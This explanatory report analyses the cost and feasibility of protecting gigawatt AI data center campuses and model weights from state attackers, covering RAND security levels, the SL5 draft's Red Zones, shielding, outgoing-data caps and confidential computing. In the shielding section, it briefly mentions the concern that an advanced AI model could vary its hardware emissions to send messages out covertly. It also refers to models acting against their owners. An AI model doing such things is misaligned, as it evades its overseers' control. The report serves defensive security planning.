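# Protecting gigawatt AI campuses against state attackers: cost and feasibility of physical security

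## AI campuses, model weights and the five security levels

The largest AI models run on campuses, which are single sites with several data center buildings and their own power supply and cooling. The biggest can now draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. Physical security is the part of their defense that deals with people and objects rather than software. It includes fences, guards, shielded rooms, and checks on the workers who build a site and the technicians who repair it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as likely attackers and warns that AI data centers are not on track to withstand them.

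### What a thief would take

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. Chips called accelerators, such as GPUs or TPUs, do the arithmetic both during training and whenever someone uses the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, limit its use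 or get it back. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

A frontier model's weights are a small file for something so valuable. RAND put their size in the terabytes. A model with two trillion weights at one byte each, for example, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Ten accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, roughly what recent chips carry, could also hold the entire model, so it would fit easily in the memory of a single rack (a cabinet with up to several dozen accelerators).

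A campus needs thousands of racks because the bottleneck is computation rather than storage. One copy of a model can answer only a limited number of requests at once, so the operator loads the same file onto many racks. On the numbers above, 400,000 accelerators could hold 40,000 identical copies. Training also requires a lot of computation. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, which a rack of 72 accelerators would need decades to complete.

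A thief needs only one copy of the weights, even if a campus holds 40,000. RAND counts the size of the file as a help in spotting or blocking unauthorized copies. Sending 2 terabytes over a one-gigabit network connection would take about four and a half hours. Physical access matters so much partly because a thief inside the building could avoid the network and carry the weights out on a drive in a coat pocket.

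### What a gigawatt looks like

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The research organization estimates them from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It ranks sites by IT power, the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. To get facility power, which includes those overheads, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence for a site.

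Epoch AI also tracks computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. One newer chip can count as two or more H100s, so this figure can differ from the actual number of chips.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power (by Epoch's multipliers) | H100-equivalents (projections for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | 820,000 (June) |
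| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW | 1.1 million (July) |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW | 1.0 million (November) |

Epoch estimates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure about 80% of the time. New Carlisle's IT power could therefore be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the three sites could easily rank in a different order.

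They also describe one moment in a fast-changing industry. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. A one-gigawatt campus is very large today but may be mid-sized by then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centers across the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so a security measure required at every site would cost the country roughly 20 to 30 times as much as at a single one-gigawatt campus.

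The largest sites also go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 may have been much faster. Epoch's series puts its computing capacity at zero at the end of February 2025 and at 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 19, less than eight months later. These dates involve some guesswork because, where it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networking.

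Construction can continue after a campus starts operating. Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents running in September 2025, 250,000 by December and 510,000 by May 2026, and the number is due to double again by November 2026. Construction crews have therefore shared the site with working accelerators for more than a year.

### The example campus

To make costs easier to compare, this report uses one hypothetical example campus with 1 gigawatt of facility power, 400,000 accelerators, 5,000 construction workers at peak and $40 billion of capital. It is close to Abilene in size and a little smaller than the other two.

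The count of 400,000 accelerators is realistic for a gigawatt campus full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, cooling included. Dividing by Epoch's multipliers leaves 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts for the chip and its share of the server. At Colossus 2 and Abilene, Epoch's figures work out to 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, each accelerator on the example campus would have to match 2.1 to 2.5 H100s, which is about what a Blackwell delivers. A site with less powerful chips would hold more of them. This check is weaker than it looks, because where Epoch knows which chips a site has, it derives the power from the chips.

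The $40 billion is somewhat higher than the one real figure at hand. The website Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch's data from May 2026, puts the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt.

The figure of 5,000 construction workers is an assumption. Satellite images and permits don't show how many people work on a site, and a real one might need half or twice as many at its peak. The permanent staff is far smaller once construction ends. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) mentions limited job creation among the reasons some communities object to data centers.

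### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

How much protection such a site needs depends on who might attack it. In 2024, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
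| SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

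RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to an armed break-in, and used the experts' judgments to score how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so SL5 includes all the measures in the four levels below it.

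The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the top rows, SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly the state wants the particular target. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure and decades of accumulated access behind them. The draft mainly considers a company close to automating AI research itself, whose models could speed up the development of better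 ones. A state might well consider $1 billion, a fortieth of the cost of the example campus, a low price for such models.

Matching the attacker's budget would not be enough for the defender either, because the attacker can spend the whole billion on the weakest spot. RAND stresses that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not close a gap elsewhere; perfect software, for example, does not help if a technician takes a bribe.

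The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Their estimates also varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human spies, much more than on ordinary hacking, so the judgments that matter most for physical security are among the least settled. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-in and even military takeover, but most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign service that wants to copy the weights without anyone noticing.

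RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities, provided they are purpose-built and only run finished models. These facilities would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which rules out much of the everyday work of a commercial campus.

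### Theft, sabotage and research secrets

"Security against states" can mean three different things, and they call for protection in different places.

RAND's five security levels address only the theft of model weights. To prevent theft, the defender has to keep outsiders and disloyal insiders away from every machine on which someone could read the weights. In principle, those machines might occupy a small part of a campus. The owner may never learn of a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

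Preventing sabotage means keeping the site running and the models unaltered. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. The attackers did not need access to model weights. Brookings points out that disabling cooling, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline, and this equipment is spread across a site, much of it outdoors. More subtly, a saboteur could leave the machines running and tamper with the model. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program to reach SL5, lists this kind of tampering separately from theft and from sabotage. Here it counts as sabotage, because the attacker wants to harm the owner's system rather than obtain a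 copy.

Protecting research secrets means keeping rivals from learning how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A state that steals a weight file gets one model it can use at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the state trains from then on, provided it has the accelerators, data and engineers to apply the technique.

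Such secrets are much harder to protect than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Physical security at a campus cannot stop a researcher from revealing them elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give research secrets their own five levels, and they think a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. The separation is not complete, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

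Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements for buildings on the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, but they do not apply every rule everywhere. Which rules apply depends on whether a company mainly fears the theft of model weights and encryption keys, or also fears sabotage, the theft of research, and AI models that act against their owners.

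## What the highest security level asks of a building

Two documents describe SL5 in physical terms. RAND's 2024 list is short and omits most of the engineering. The SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers details such as doors, conduits and decibel values, but it is only version 0.1 and some of its biggest questions are still open.

### RAND's list

Ordinary commercial data centers already meet the lower physical requirements. At SL2, guards must keep unauthorized people out and staff must log visitors. RAND considers these requirements met if a company stores its weights with a standard cloud provider. The requirements grow quickly from SL3 upward.

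| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines | Guards and electronic systems on every route, at all times | Several armed guards as well as electronic systems, at all times |
| Entry | Authorized people only | Further approval even for two people together; a paper and a digital record of every entry | Nobody works on the system alone |
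| Devices and bugs | Sweeps for intruders about every hour and for unauthorized devices about every month | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Inspection of all machines about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
| Building and emissions | Nothing specific | No view through windows, no thin walls shared with outsiders, no untrusted devices in the room | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

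The bottom right cell of the table covers most of the construction work without describing it. US agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in a SCIF, a room or building that meets the rules of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). RAND refers readers to those rules in a single sentence and advises asking the government for the full specifications. A company would need equivalent protection but not government accreditation.

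Under RAND's SL4, the protected area can be anything from one device to an entire data center, depending on where the operator sets its security perimeter. A cloud customer needs at least a separate room for its hardware, so renting a few racks in a shared hall is not enough. SL4 also bars outside firms from the protected area, which complicates repairs that need the manufacturer's expertise.

Governments have run guarded and shielded rooms for decades, so nothing in the table needs to be invented. When RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, the main obstacle seems to have been missing hardware. RAND wanted a device that could run a model for customers, withstand physical attack and never release the weights to anyone, and it knew of no existing example. The physical work would still be slow, and RAND warned that some SL5 measures may take years, partly because companies would have to rethink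 how they build data centers.

They also expected companies to need help from the national security community. A company can hire guards and pour concrete by itself, but it can't easily find out what a foreign intelligence service can pick up from across the road or which hardware suppliers that service has infiltrated. Facility security is one of the five areas of work in the national program that IFP proposes.

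Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Constant supervision and a ban on phones are both measures of this kind, so people inside a company may resist even the measures that look simple in the table.

### Walking into a Red Zone

The SL5 Task Force wants US AI companies to be able to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A company can hardly rebuild the walls of a working data hall in that time, so Thiergart and colleagues limit version 0.1 to measures that need years of preparation. They write these measures as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to version 0.1 but don't necessarily endorse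 all of it.

The draft divides buildings into two kinds of space. A Red Zone is a hardened area where people and machines may handle protected information, which includes model weights and some research. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. Every machine on the protected network, and every desk where someone uses that network, must be in a Red Zone. The rules therefore apply to an office in San Francisco with such desks as well as to the campus.

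A cooling company's technician who comes to replace a pump inside a Red Zone first passes through several outer layers, such as a perimeter fence, the building's own access control and a restricted area around the zone. The draft gives these layers as examples, not fixed requirements. They are meant to make it more likely that someone notices an intruder before he reaches the Red Zone, and the draft recommends that companies consider them when choosing a site and laying out its buildings.

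She enters the zone through a vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Every entrance and exit has one. She has to prove her identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind her. She leaves her phone outside because the draft bans all wireless devices from Red Zones, along with cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment.

The draft replaces government clearances with five tiers of company vetting. Only people in the top tier may enter unescorted, so even employees in the second-highest tier need an escort. Someone from the top tier stays with the technician the whole time she is inside, and the company logs everything she does. Two authorized people must be present in the zone at all times, so even a ten-minute job ties up some of the most thoroughly vetted staff. The rule is still looser than RAND's SL4, under which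 the technician could not have entered.

At the highest security level, the walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. The barrier must also muffle sound so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation. Air ducts, power lines and fire suppression pipes may pass through only if they leave no gap. Sealing these openings is much harder in a data hall than in an office. Nearly all the electricity that enters the hall leaves it as heat, and removing that heat on a gigawatt campus requires large pipes or ducts through the walls of every hall.

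Some of these rules fit a data hall badly. Soundproofing, for example, makes more sense in a room where people discuss secrets than in one full of loud servers. A company may leave some rules out, but Thiergart and colleagues don't list which ones each threat requires. They also suggest that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

#### Alarms and cables

Sensors monitor every way into the zone, and motion detectors cover the inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the company keeps its secrets in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if it does not. A running server rack can't go in such a container, so a data hall would presumably have to meet the 5-minute limit.

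A fast portable drive that writes 2 gigabytes per second would need about 17 minutes to copy a 2-terabyte model. The thief would have less than a third of it if guards arrived after 5 minutes, and most of it if they arrived after 15. A thief who pulled the storage drives out of a server and ran would need far less than 5 minutes. The operator has to rely on the outer layers to slow his escape and on encryption to make the drives useless.

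Cables that leave the Red Zone also need protection. The draft sets aside an isolated group of machines, the Weight Enclave, for direct work with the weights. Any Enclave traffic that crosses the zone's boundary must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted and only going to the next building. This is stricter than the rules for classified rooms, which require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The extra layer would protect the weights if a state had secretly broken the encryption, but a campus with several Red Zones needs an alarmed conduit for each link that carries Enclave traffic between them.

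#### Stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power use varies with what it is computing. A spy can sometimes recover information from either. TEMPEST is the US government's name for measures against this. In the draft, these include radio shielding around the whole Red Zone and dedicated equipment that smooths out the zone's power draw, so that nobody can learn anything from the power lines.

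Each rack that handles protected models in a Weight Enclave needs a second layer of shielding. Its enclosure must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. If every accelerator on the example campus worked with protected weights, at 72 to a rack, the operator would need about 5,600 enclosures.

Thiergart and colleagues say that shielding the racks inside an already shielded room provides a backup and separates machines within the room. They also worry that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They don't estimate how much of a model's weights a spy could recover from emissions, so the draft alone isn't enough to judge whether two layers of shielding are worth the money.

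### Questions the draft leaves open

The draft does not yet specify how far a Weight Enclave must be from everything else, but lists separate racks, separate rooms and separate buildings as possibilities. This choice may affect cost more than any other open question in the document. Separate racks would let protected and ordinary machines share a hall, while separate buildings would force a company to decide before construction which buildings will ever hold weights, and to keep to that decision as its needs changed.

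The amount of shielding is also undecided. One passage of the draft requires 100 decibels for racks, but an appendix leaves open whether a lower specification would be enough. The draft also doesn't specify which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to. TEMPEST zones normally reflect how close an eavesdropper could get, so a hall in the middle of a large fenced campus might need less shielding than one beside a public road.

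Thiergart and colleagues also ask how well power, cooling and fire suppression must be isolated when several Red Zones share them. Sharing saves money, but one act of sabotage could then stop several zones at once, and a common power line might carry signals out. Strict isolation could mean separate cooling plants and electrical equipment for each zone. But a chiller or transformer needs no network path to the weights, so much of this equipment could probably stand in a Black Zone with lighter protection.

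A government official decides whether a SCIF meets the rules. The draft instead gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and leaves open whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the officer has no access to classified knowledge about how foreign services get into buildings and works for a company that loses money every day a finished hall stands idle. Self-certification has one clear advantage, which is that a company can start without waiting for a government office to take on a type of building it has never accredited before.

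### What ordinary standards ask for

Some of this, such as a fence and a mantrap, is already mainstream advice. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends that owners plan security from the first design stage, use several overlapping layers and consider threats when they choose a location. It also advises against locations that would be excessively expensive to secure.

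Common security standards may not cover the more unusual parts of SL5, such as protection against emissions. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared widely used standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of audit for cloud companies. The study found that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training. It also found that data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions unless the site is classified, so an operator could hold all the usual certificates and have no shielding.

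The study also points out that existing standards don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that long training runs regularly save so that they can resume after a failure. These copies are portable, so the room with the storage drives may need as much physical protection as the halls with the accelerators, even though it uses a tiny fraction of the power.

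Without a suitable standard, companies either treat an AI campus like any other data center or make up their own rules, which outsiders struggle to assess. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from an established catalog such as SP 800-53 and adding what AI sites need. The SL5 draft, published the following month, does this.

The US standards agency, NIST, has begun its own work, but its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment. It assigns the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The draft divides a data center into zones by function, such as computing and storage, rather than by room, and it has no rule for the server room door.

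The two drafts also start from different kinds of data center. SP 800-239 mostly describes a site that several customers share and that answers outside requests through a gateway, while the SL5 draft cuts its protected network off from all outside networks. SP 800-239 could still help a company defend its public-facing systems, but it can't replace the SL5 draft and doesn't claim to. It acknowledges that established standards for AI data center security are lacking.

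NIST's work on buildings was still at the workshop stage this summer. Its agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes a session on construction, power, and physical and personnel security, chaired by people from the US military's supercomputing program. The agenda also lists talks on a framework for an AI data center security standard and on a standard for SL3, two levels below the SL5 Task Force's target.

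IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and only later reaching the levels needed to protect against states. That order works better for software, which companies can update, than for buildings. The largest campuses are being built so quickly that a standard addressing state attackers only in its final phase could arrive after the halls it was meant for are full of accelerators.

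## Protecting racks, halls or the whole campus

Shielding and constant escorts would be much easier to afford if they only had to cover a few racks. Whether that is possible depends on where the weights have to be, and a busy campus needs them in many places.

### How many machines hold the weights

An accelerator needs a model's weights unencrypted in its own memory for every step of training and every answer the model gives. Homomorphic encryption could in theory remove this need, because it lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for large AI models. An operator therefore can't keep the weights in one vault and have accelerators elsewhere on the campus use them from there.

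A rack of 72 accelerators with 200 gigabytes each has 14.4 terabytes of memory, enough for seven copies of a 2-terabyte model. In practice it holds fewer, because the accelerators also need memory for the requests they are handling. Training takes more memory per copy because the machines store extra numbers for every weight to guide the next adjustment, so a single copy in training could fill a rack or more.

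The table shows how far the weights spread on the example campus if each copy for answering requests needs ten accelerators.

| Share of the campus working with protected weights | Accelerators | Racks of 72 | Copies, at most | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 56 | 400 | 10 MW |
| 10% | 40,000 | 560 | 4,000 | 100 MW |
| 50% | 200,000 | 2,800 | 20,000 | 500 MW |
| 100% | 400,000 | 5,600 | 40,000 | 1,000 MW |

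The number of racks also depends on how many accelerators the operator puts in each one. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a standard cabinet with 32 accelerators. With these cabinets, the full campus would need 12,500 shielded enclosures instead of 5,600.

Which row applies depends partly on which models are covered. Thiergart and colleagues reserve the Weight Enclave for "covered models", which pass a capability threshold that the company itself chooses. A company could, at least in theory, shrink its enclave by choosing a high threshold.

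It also depends on what the campus is running. A frontier training run can occupy most of a campus for months, which puts it near the bottom row. Afterwards, the operator might use the same halls to serve customers or run experiments. Brookings notes that ongoing research and running finished models appear to take a growing share of computing, but outsiders can't easily see how a company divides its accelerators between these jobs.

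The SL5 draft doesn't allow a company to offer a covered model to the public, because the protected network has no outside connection. Only the company's own staff can use the model. Most AI companies today would give up a great deal under this rule. The kind of company Thiergart and colleagues have in mind would lose less, because its best model would be worth more for internal research than for sale.

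A small enclave saves less than the table suggests. Experiments designed by a covered model run outside the enclave but on the protected network, and every machine on that network must be in a Red Zone. For example, only 10% of the accelerators might need shielded enclosures, while half the campus needs mantraps, escorts and continuous walls.

Securing a rack or a whole campus doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer.

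### Four possible boundaries

A company that knows which machines will hold covered weights can draw the line in roughly four places.

| Boundary | What it protects | What stays exposed | What work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded racks or pods (groups of racks) | Weights in those racks, mainly against stray signals | The racks themselves, to anyone allowed into the hall; power and cooling | Quick access to the hardware |
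| Hardened hall or building | All machines and weights inside | Power and cooling equipment outside the walls | Unescorted visits; moving protected work to an ordinary hall |
| Separate small facility, such as RAND's SIDC | Finished models and the data users send them | The campus that trained the model; outside power | Training, frequent software changes, most commercial services |
| Whole campus | Weights, accelerators, and power and cooling equipment on the site | Power lines and water supply beyond the fence; research in offices elsewhere | Open deliveries; construction and maintenance by unvetted crews |

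Shielding a rack mainly stops signals, and anyone who can reach the rack can try to open it. The SL5 draft keeps a Red Zone and puts the shielded racks inside it. Using shielded racks as the main boundary looks cheapest because ordinary machines could share the rest of the hall, but it could work only if the chips themselves withstood physical attack.

A hall is a more natural unit to protect, because it already has walls and only a few doors to guard. If the example campus had ten equal halls, the 10% case in the earlier table would fit in one. But if next year's model needs six halls, the other five must already have the right walls, conduits and pipe openings.

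#### RAND's small facility

RAND's secure inference data center, or SIDC, is the most restrictive of the four. It does only inference, which means running a finished model. RAND divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. The designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components do what their specifications say. They would also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, because each one is another possible way in for attackers.

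A facility like this could be much smaller than a gigawatt campus. With 1,000 accelerators, it would draw about 2.5 megawatts, or 1/400 of the example campus's power. It could hold up to 100 copies of the 2-terabyte model, which might be plenty for a group of intelligence analysts.

RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It suggests detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim that proven technology is enough still needs to be demonstrated in a working building.

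In the March 2026 slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and the security consultant William Young describe how they arrived at such a strict design for protecting an AI data center from a state (Comer and Young, 2026). They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data center had to perform, and then removed as many steps and features as they could. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

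Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, hardening an ordinary campus is a poor way to stop the theft of weights, however much the owner spends. Their slides include no measurements to support the conclusion, but it fits RAND's decision to design a new type of building.

The SIDC can't protect a model before it arrives. Someone first has to train the model on a much larger site, and a rival could steal the weights there. That copy would be just as useful as one stolen from the SIDC. A company that trains frontier models therefore still needs a protected campus or hall, even if it also uses an SIDC.

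### A speed limit on outgoing data

The Weight Enclave's most unusual defense is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. An intruder who controls all the software inside still can't send data any faster. The time needed to steal a file over the network is simply

time = size / rate

At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending out one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Limiting outgoing data is attractive because the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can steal more than that.

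Thiergart and colleagues want companies to choose the cap based on the size of the model and the threat, and don't set a number themselves. The size estimate should allow for compression, because a thief can compress the weights and accept some damage to the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work from 2024 which found that about 1 bit per weight is likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. At that rate, a model with two trillion weights would take up a quarter of a terabyte.

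| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send a compressed copy of 0.25 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 231 days |

A cap of 1 megabit per second looks safe in the middle column but much less safe in the right one. In the draft, the cap is also meant to work when nobody notices the theft, so the operator can't count on interrupting it after a week. To stop a thief from getting a compressed copy out within a year, the cap would have to be about 63 kilobits per second, close to the speed of a dial-up modem. That assumes the thief can use all of the capacity. If legitimate traffic used half of it, the theft would take twice as long.

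*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that rate limits only work if they apply to all outgoing connections from every place that stores the weights. An attacker could get around them through one forgotten backup server with a fast connection.

#### What still gets through

Legitimate users have to share the same narrow connection. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could send about 31,000 tokens of plain English text per second, assuming four characters per token and no compression. That is less than one token per second for each of 40,000 accelerators, and modern accelerators can each produce hundreds. A large enclave would therefore have to discard or condense most of what its models write.

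Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the results. The model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to a less capable model outside the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a similar split for answering users, in which the strongest model sends very short answers to a weaker one that writes the full text. Ordinary text compression also helps, because text usually compresses better than weights.

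*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, though it doesn't give a rate. The paper also recommends allowing an outgoing message only when it matches an incoming request. Malicious software inside could then send data out only if an accomplice outside kept requesting it.

A cap on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it makes physical theft more attractive, because a thief can carry out in ten minutes what would take half a year to send. The calculation above holds only inside a boundary where guards and searches keep drives from leaving. The draft makes an exception for large transfers, which travel on encrypted physical media, so the operator also has to protect these drives and store their keys somewhere else.

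#### Training across several sites

Accelerators that train a model together have to exchange updates, often every few seconds. A full exchange can involve about as much data as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange for the 2-terabyte model would take 185 days.

A much looser cap would not prevent theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers bandwidth limits as a way to prevent distributed training, and estimates that making each exchange take ten hours may be enough to deter developers. For the example model, that corresponds to 444 megabits per second, hundreds of times faster than any cap that would deter a thief. Any cap tight enough to stop theft would also stop conventional training between enclaves.

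The SL5 draft goes further by requiring each enclave to be in a single physical facility and banning direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities. This seems to allow an enclave to span several buildings on one campus, since the draft has rules for encrypted links between buildings, but it doesn't say so explicitly. The draft describes one speculative way to train across sites, in which couriers carry updates between them on encrypted drives once a day. That would allow 100 exchanges in a 100-day run, and the draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible.

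It is still unclear whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough against a state. Until someone answers that, the rule encourages companies to train each covered model on one huge campus, which makes theft harder but gives a saboteur a single target.

### Decrypting weights only inside the chip

The boundary could be much smaller if people near the machines couldn't read the weights. Confidential computing aims to stop them from doing so with hardware that keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip.

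The process starts with a check called attestation, in which the accelerator uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running. A separate key server checks the statement and, if it is valid, releases the key to the weights. The accelerator decrypts the weights internally, does its calculations and encrypts the results before sending them out. The server's main processor only passes along encrypted data, and a technician who steals a drive or taps a cable gets nothing useful.

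If confidential computing worked against a state with physical access, the strictest security boundary could shrink from the hall to the chip. An operator could let outside technicians replace fans and network cables with far fewer precautions. The technology would also help companies that don't own their campus, such as OpenAI at Abilene. NVIDIA says its confidential computing lets a model's owner keep exclusive control of the weights even on a customer's premises. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it depends on what kind of attacker the product is meant to withstand.

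RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report set three conditions: protection against physical attack, a key generated and stored inside the protected environment, and signed code that someone has audited for leaks.

#### Where current chips fall short

Thiergart and colleagues add requirements for the accelerator. It must control its own memory, so that an attacker who has taken over the main processor can't read protected regions. It must encrypt traffic to other accelerators and run only signed code. Its compute cores and memory need protection against tampering, because the weights are readable there. The chip might also erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

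According to the draft, commercial accelerators did not meet all of these requirements as of March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected environment. Current products also don't prevent an attacker from leaking the weights by combining permitted operations that are harmless individually. The draft mentions two possible fixes, checking the order of operations or running only a few large operations that someone has examined in advance. It leaves open whether either is practical for training.

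The biggest problem for a campus is that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products should withstand. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to break confidential-computing protections on Intel and AMD processors. An SL5 attacker could afford much better equipment. Blackwell accelerators depend on the main processor for part of their security, so a successful attack on that processor can undermine the accelerator too.

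*CloakLM* (2026) notes that software for running models usually stores the weights in large continuous blocks of accelerator memory and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who gains access to that memory can reconstruct the model, even if the connections are encrypted. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights across memory in a scrambled order. This would make theft harder, but a company facing a state attacker would still need tamper protection.

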